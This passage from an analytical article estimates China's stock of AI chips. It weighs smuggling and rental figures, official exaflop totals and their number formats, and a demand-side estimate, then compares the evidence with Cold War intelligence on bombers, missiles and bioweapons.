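Megaspeed's 50,000 missing Nvidia chips are harder to classify. They count as smuggled if they are in China, or as rented if they are in Malaysia and Chinese companies rent them. An analyst who adds Epoch AI's smuggling estimate to Zakaria's rental estimate may count them twice.

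*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. But two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Epoch AI's diversion estimate rests on a rough calculation that scales up the known cases. If Nvidia is right, that calculation would give about 435,000 H100e instead of 610,000.

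### What the official totals measure

On April 21, 2026, Zhang Yunming, China's vice minister of industry and information technology, said the country's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1,882 exaflops by the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). An exaflop is $10^{18}$ operations per second. The figure is hard to interpret without the number format, because chips do simple calculations much faster than precise ones. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) supplied the format a week later, giving the total as 1.88 million petaflops in FP16, a 16-bit format. An H100 can do about $0.99 \times 10^{15}$ of these operations per second, so the conversion is

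$$\frac{1{,}882 \times 10^{18}}{0.99 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.9 \text{ million H100e}$$

The result matches the quick estimate of 1.9 million almost exactly, but the two are for dates three months apart. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the National Data Administration's figure for the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops, or about 1.6 million H100e.

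It is also unclear whether the official figures include smuggled chips. The official 1.6 million should be compared with the full 2.0 million H100e if data center operators report smuggled chips, and with the 1.36 million in the first two rows of the table if they don't. It lies between the two, so it fits either reading about equally well.

Another uncertainty could halve the official total. Nvidia usually advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips half the multiplications and doubles the number on the data sheet. CGTN doesn't specify whether China's total uses these doubled speeds. If it all does, 1,882 exaflops is only about 950,000 H100e. The total can't be in a 32-bit format, because an H100 is so much slower at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic that 1,882 exaflops would equal 28 million H100s, more than all the AI chips in the world.

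Older Chinese figures probably used a 32-bit format. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) relayed a ministry figure of 90 exaflops for the end of 2024, while *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 exaflops in FP16 for June 2025. No known supply of chips could have increased the stock almost ninefold in six months. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had stated its 2025 target for total computing capacity, 300 exaflops, in a 32-bit format. The simplest explanation for the jump is therefore that officials switched from 32-bit to 16-bit figures.

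| Date | Official figure | H100e, if 16-bit without sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 exaflops | probably a different format |
| June 2025 | 788 exaflops | 0.8 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 exaflops | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 exaflops | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 exaflops | 2.2 million |

Even the 16-bit figures grow suspiciously fast. The total doubled in the second half of 2025, an increase of about 810,000 H100e. Huawei's reported shipments for the whole year amounted to at most 620,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's median estimate for a year of smuggling is 480,000. The market research firm IDC had forecast only 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year, according to Tao. Deliveries may have come late in the year, or officials may have started counting more facilities.

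The June 2026 figure comes from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), which also gives a "utilization rate" of 71.4% for computing facilities nationwide. This rate is probably the share of racks with equipment in them. An analyst who mistook it for the share of peak speed that the chips achieve would overestimate China's training runs several times over.

Regional figures allow a rough check against satellite images. Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). If that is also a 16-bit figure, it equals about 367,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimates for two campuses there, Huawei's at Horinger and VNET's in Ulanqab, total 204,000 H100e. That is a little over half of the official figure, which is believable for a region with many other data centers. If the official figure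 used doubled speeds, the two campuses' estimated total would exceed it. This is modest evidence that the official figures don't use doubled speeds, though Epoch AI's estimates for the two campuses could instead be too high.

### The claim that China has 6,000 times more compute

In April 2026, a South China Morning Post article, republished by The Star as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), suggested that China might have a "dark pool" of computing power. The article compared the ministry's 1,882 exaflops with China's total on the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. Dividing the ministry's figure by 6,000 gives a Top500 total of about 0.3 exaflops.

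The Top500 lists individual machines whose owners choose to submit results, so it doesn't estimate a country's computing power. China has stopped submitting its best machines, and most owners of ordinary AI data centers don't take part. The ranking also uses much more precise arithmetic than AI does. According to the article, 1,882 exaflops would be only 120 to 230 by the Top500's standard, which cuts the ratio from 6,000 to between about 400 and 700. The rest of the gap comes from comparing a whole country's AI data centers with a short list of supercomputers.

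The same method would show an enormous "dark pool" in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's roughly 20 million H100e. That is about 14,000 exaflops in a 16-bit format, more than 7,000 times the speed of El Capitan, the American machine at the top of the list. The ministry's figure is unremarkable compared with actual estimates of China's AI chips.

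### When two estimates share one source

Agreement between estimates is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Suppose $n$ estimates each have a typical error of $\sigma$ on a logarithmic scale, and any two of the errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If three independent estimates are each typically off by a factor of 2, their average is typically off by a factor of 1.5. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by a factor of 1.9, so the second and third estimates add almost nothing.

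The estimates of China's compute are closely related. Zakaria took his figures for legal Nvidia imports and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI, so their sum, 1.16 million H100e, is close to Epoch AI's 1.2 million. His smuggling estimate and Epoch AI's both build on CNAS's. The Supermicro charges of March 2026 raised his median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, and the same case is the largest in Epoch AI's list. Zakaria and Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS estimate, also commented on Epoch AI's report. Their comments probably improved the report but made the estimates less independent.

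Official-looking sources may be repeating the same data. The Federal Reserve (2026) charts AI computing clusters by country using Epoch AI's data, and describes the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Tao also cites Epoch AI for a Chinese share of about 15% of world compute. An Epoch AI dataset from that period, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centers as Chinese companies did in 2025, but the figure comes from the research firm Rhodium Group.

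Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared customs records and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 94,000 processors at the roughly $34,000 each that Megaspeed paid. Trade records also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and some of the servers may have held no AI chips. Still, the gap comes from customs records rather than indictments or dealers' accounts, so it supports the smuggling estimates more than another reading of the same press reports would.

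Customs data also support the national total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes an October 2026 analysis in which about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Ten percent of the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025 is 2.0 million. The analysis includes chips made in China, which customs records don't cover, so only the imported part is a new check on the total.

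A single report can mix new and borrowed evidence. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and trade data for diverted chips. That search was new, but C4ADS took its figure of $4.6 billion for Megaspeed's imports from Bloomberg and The New York Times, so that figure adds nothing to an estimate that already uses their reporting.

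### Starting from demand

The most striking agreement comes from a companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. Nick Corvino estimated how much computing China's AI services need, without using chip sales. He and Zakaria both arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and they didn't compare results until both had finished.

Corvino's calculation has four steps:

1. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other services need about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
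2. Chips serving users are busy only 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 of them.
3. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, so the full stock is 2.8 million.

The answer depends heavily on the last step. With 10% instead of 20%, the stock would be 5.6 million, and with 30% it would be 1.9 million. Corvino chose 20% based on conversations and the range others commonly suggest, and he acknowledges that both articles could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

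The last step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. If 20% of the whole stock is working at any moment, the number to divide by 20% is the compute in use, which is 237,000 for services plus an average of about 34,000 for training. That gives a total stock of about 1.4 million. The two methods are independent, but their agreement looks like luck.

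### Ranking the sources

The table ranks the main sources by how useful they would probably be to a government whose relations with its rival had broken down. The order and the last column are judgments, because nobody has measured how useful these sources would remain in a confrontation between AI powers.

| Source | What it reveals | Typical error | Delay | In open hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
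| 1. Satellite images | Power capacity of known sites | Within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time; larger for chips | Days to weeks | Holds up well |
| 2. Tests of released models | A minimum for capability | Lags of 3 to 8 months, depending on the test | Days to weeks after release | Ends if the rival stops releasing models |
| 3. Factory evidence | Domestic chip output | About 20 to 40% for past output; forecasts differ up to fourfold | Months | Holds up fairly well, but samples get scarcer |
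| 4. Spies and intercepts | Plans, methods, unreleased models | Unknown; the rival may plant material | Days to years | Access is harder and discovery more dangerous |
| 5. Company accounts and customs data | Legal chip imports | About 15 to 25% | One to three months | Loses value as legal trade stops |
| 6. Smuggling cases and dealers | Illegal chip imports | A factor of about 2.4 | Often more than a year | Court cases continue, but reporters lose access to dealers |
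| 7. Official statistics | National and regional totals | A factor of 2 if the format is unclear | Weeks to months | The rival can withhold or falsify them |
| 8. Careers and papers | Specialties, team changes | A poor guide to capability | Months | Travel limits and secrecy reduce it |

The order in which to rank the sources of evidence would depend on the question. A government that mainly wanted to know a rival's intentions would put spies first, while one judging capability would put tests first, as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their best models.

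### What Washington and Beijing can each see

Beijing can learn more about American AI hardware from public sources than Washington can about Chinese hardware. Permits and Epoch AI's database cover American data centers much better than Chinese ones. Epoch AI also lists the largest American chip owners individually but groups all Chinese owners together. It estimates that Google's own chips amount to almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The top of that interval is about 1.5 times the bottom, while the top of the interval for all of China is twice the bottom. Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute five leading developers, including OpenAI, use for research, training and serving users.

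The difference is larger for future projects. The Federal Reserve charted planned clusters through 2030 but left China out because it had too little information. A Chinese analyst can read about many American data centers years before they open, and can learn much of what Americans know about each other's chips as easily as an American can.

Washington has its own advantages. It can demand records from Nvidia and American cloud companies, and its testers can download China's best open-weight models. China also publishes totals for its national computing capacity, which the United States doesn't do because private companies own most American capacity and measure it in different ways.

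Chinese state media sometimes publish specific figures on local projects. In October, Xinhua reported that one development zone in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, had 22 computing projects and nearly 30,000 construction workers. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 490 megawatts, and local forecasts put the 2026 figure at 9 billion. American analysts can compare these numbers with satellite images, though some of the electricity powers ordinary data storage.

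Open hostility would probably increase Beijing's advantage in learning about its rival's hardware. The Chinese government could quickly order companies and officials to stop publishing, whereas the United States would need new laws, and probably court fights, to close permit files and company accounts to the public. These comparisons cover only public evidence, and either government's secret sources could change them.

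### Bombers, missiles and germs

During the Cold War, American analysts badly overestimated some Soviet forces and underestimated others. At a Soviet air show in July 1955, Western observers thought they saw a large number of new Bison heavy bombers, apparently because the same planes flew past more than once. American analysts projected that the Soviet Union could have several hundred heavy bombers by the end of the decade, and politicians warned of a "bomber gap". American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in July 1956, and the photographs showed far fewer. The Soviet Union built only about a hundred Bisons.

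A similar "missile gap" followed. In June 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. That September, after studying images from the new Corona satellites, it cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Later evidence suggests the true number was about four.

In both cases, analysts worked out what Soviet factories could produce and assumed that they were producing it. Analysts could easily make the same mistake with AI chips, for instance by assuming that Envision's campus in Ulanqab already holds the million chips it has room for. Better images can correct such errors because bombers, launchers and data centers are large and hard to move.

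The Soviet biological weapons program was much harder to judge from overhead images. Equipment for growing bacteria can serve a vaccine factory or a weapons plant, and the buildings look much the same. In 1972, Moscow signed a treaty banning such weapons, then expanded its secret program, partly through Biopreparat, an organization that also did civilian pharmaceutical work. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments suspected the cause, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat.

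Western agencies learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program largely from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. They described a program that employed tens of thousands of people, far larger than the agencies had believed.

Counting AI hardware is more like the missile gap, because better images and trade records should continue to improve estimates of how many chips a country has and expose the wildest claims. Judging what the chips are doing is closer to the biological weapons case, because the same data center can serve a chatbot or train a hacking system for the security services. Unlike Biopreparat, which never offered its weapons to the public, most AI companies want customers to use their best models, so outsiders can test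 them. If Chinese companies stopped releasing models, observers could still count buildings but would depend on insiders for most of what they now learn from testing.
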